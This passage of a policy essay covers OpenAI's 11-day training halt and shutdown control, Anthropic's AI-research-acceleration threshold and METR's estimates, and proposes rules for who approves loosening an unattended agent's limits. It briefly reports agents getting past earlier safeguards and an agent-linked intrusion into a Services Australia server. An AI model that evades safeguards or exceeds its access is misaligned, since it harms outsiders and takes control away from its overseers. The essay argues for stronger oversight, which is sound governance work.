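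According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI halted training for 11 days after the September chatbot incident. The company then built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control shortens only the delay after the decision to stop, so OpenAI also needs people to decide faster than they did in September.

Evidence clearly played a part here, as agents had got past the old safeguards. But OpenAI also had lawsuits to answer and customers to reassure, and both favoured tighter rules. Outsiders will learn more about how much evidence matters when the company's interests favour looser ones. The 2025 version of the framework let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged the adjustment and judged that the overall risk would not rise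 meaningfully. The clause at least requires the company to admit when competition is the reason for a change. If OpenAI ever uses it, an outside assessor should check the claim about risk before the adjustment takes effect.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's policy threshold for using AI to speed up AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration. This test applies as soon as Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

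The company's public position changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that early indicators point to an acceleration of less than two times |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
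| 5 November | METR publishes an estimate of 1.9 times |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem to meet the threshold, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

The last two entries are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress.

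METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

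Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed this threshold by November. She works at METR but took no part in the study. She also explains why doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger gain in each researcher's productivity. Progress depends on computing power as well as ideas, so the ideas would have to improve models two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding those ideas takes experiments, which also need computing power. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model. Someone who treats a survey answer of "twice as productive" as a doubling of progress would therefore raise the alarm far too early.

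Much of the dispute comes from the wording of the rule. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule required Anthropic to act once it couldn't rule out a doubling, the company had crossed the threshold. If it required action only after a doubling was shown with the same confidence, the company was well short, because the interval would have had to start at 2 or higher. When a threshold is near the limits of measurement, the rule needs to specify who bears the burden of proof, or each side can read the same result its own way.

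Anthropic changed its description of the threshold twice in 15 days. Its research can hardly have sped up that much between 26 October and 10 November, so the new wording probably came from new analysis, METR's study or lawyers worried about what a prospectus must disclose. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 10 November filing offered shares worth up to $64.4 billion. With that much money at stake, Anthropic could have had a reason to describe its research as either faster or slower, because faster research might attract investors and worry regulators.

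Crossing the threshold also required less of Anthropic than a promise to pause would have. The policy calls for closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, security research and systematic checks of whether models keep to their intended aims. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company planned to have taken specific steps against theft and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. Zinner notes that the policy lists stricter measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone.

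Expected acceleration is a sensible basis for an early warning, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. However, outsiders cannot easily check such expectations. Anthropic removed the forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

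According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Amodei's essay at the end of the month added the 14-day wait and the delay to pretraining. Outsiders could check the threshold decision itself only if Anthropic disclosed the forecasts behind it. If Anthropic can't publish them yet, it could deposit a dated copy with an outside body, which could compare the forecasts with the results a year later.

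### Who should approve a loosening

Anthropic and OpenAI each approved their own changes, so outsiders had to guess at the motives. A developer can safely be allowed to tighten its own rules, because it bears most of the harm if that proves to be a mistake. Loosening them puts other people at risk, so someone who doesn't profit from the change should decide. For the unattended agent, the overseer should make that decision, with a written opinion from the outside assessor.

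The overseer has interests too. It may want a smaller workload or good relations with the developer, or it may refuse every loosening because people blame regulators for accidents more than for delays. Published reasons and an appeal help against both. An eleventh step of the minimum might read (with illustrative periods):

11. Revision.
   - Expiry. Permission to run the agent ends after twelve months unless the overseer renews it.
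   - Review. The overseer reviews the procedure every six months, each time the total number of runs doubles, after any serious harm to an outsider, and when the agent can do something that the developer's written reasons ruled out.
   - Tightening. A serious harm, a failure of the logs or a late notice to an outsider immediately halves the number of runs allowed at once. The developer may appeal afterwards.
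   - Loosening. The overseer publishes the proposed change, the evidence, the assessor's opinion and the result that would reverse it, then allows 30 days for comment. Nobody who would profit from the change may approve it. A person appointed to speak for outsiders may ask the appeal body to suspend it.
   - Trial period. A loosened requirement returns to its old form after six months unless the overseer finds that the results support the change.
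   - Definitions. A new definition counts as a loosening if any past incident would no longer fall under it.

If the overseer decides late on a renewal, the agent continues under its existing limits while the appeal body decides, so neither side gains by stalling. The comment period can't apply to urgent repairs. When a log search produces more false alarms than staff can handle, they should be able to adjust it the same day, as long as the new version still catches every real incident in the records.

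The same check applies to the rule on definitions. The developer might propose to notify outsiders only when its agent has caused damage, because the present list produces too many notices. Even if the change looks minor, the overseer can test it by applying the new wording to the incidents of 2026. The Medicare intrusion did little damage, so it might not have required notice, and Services Australia might never have heard that its server accepted commands from strangers.
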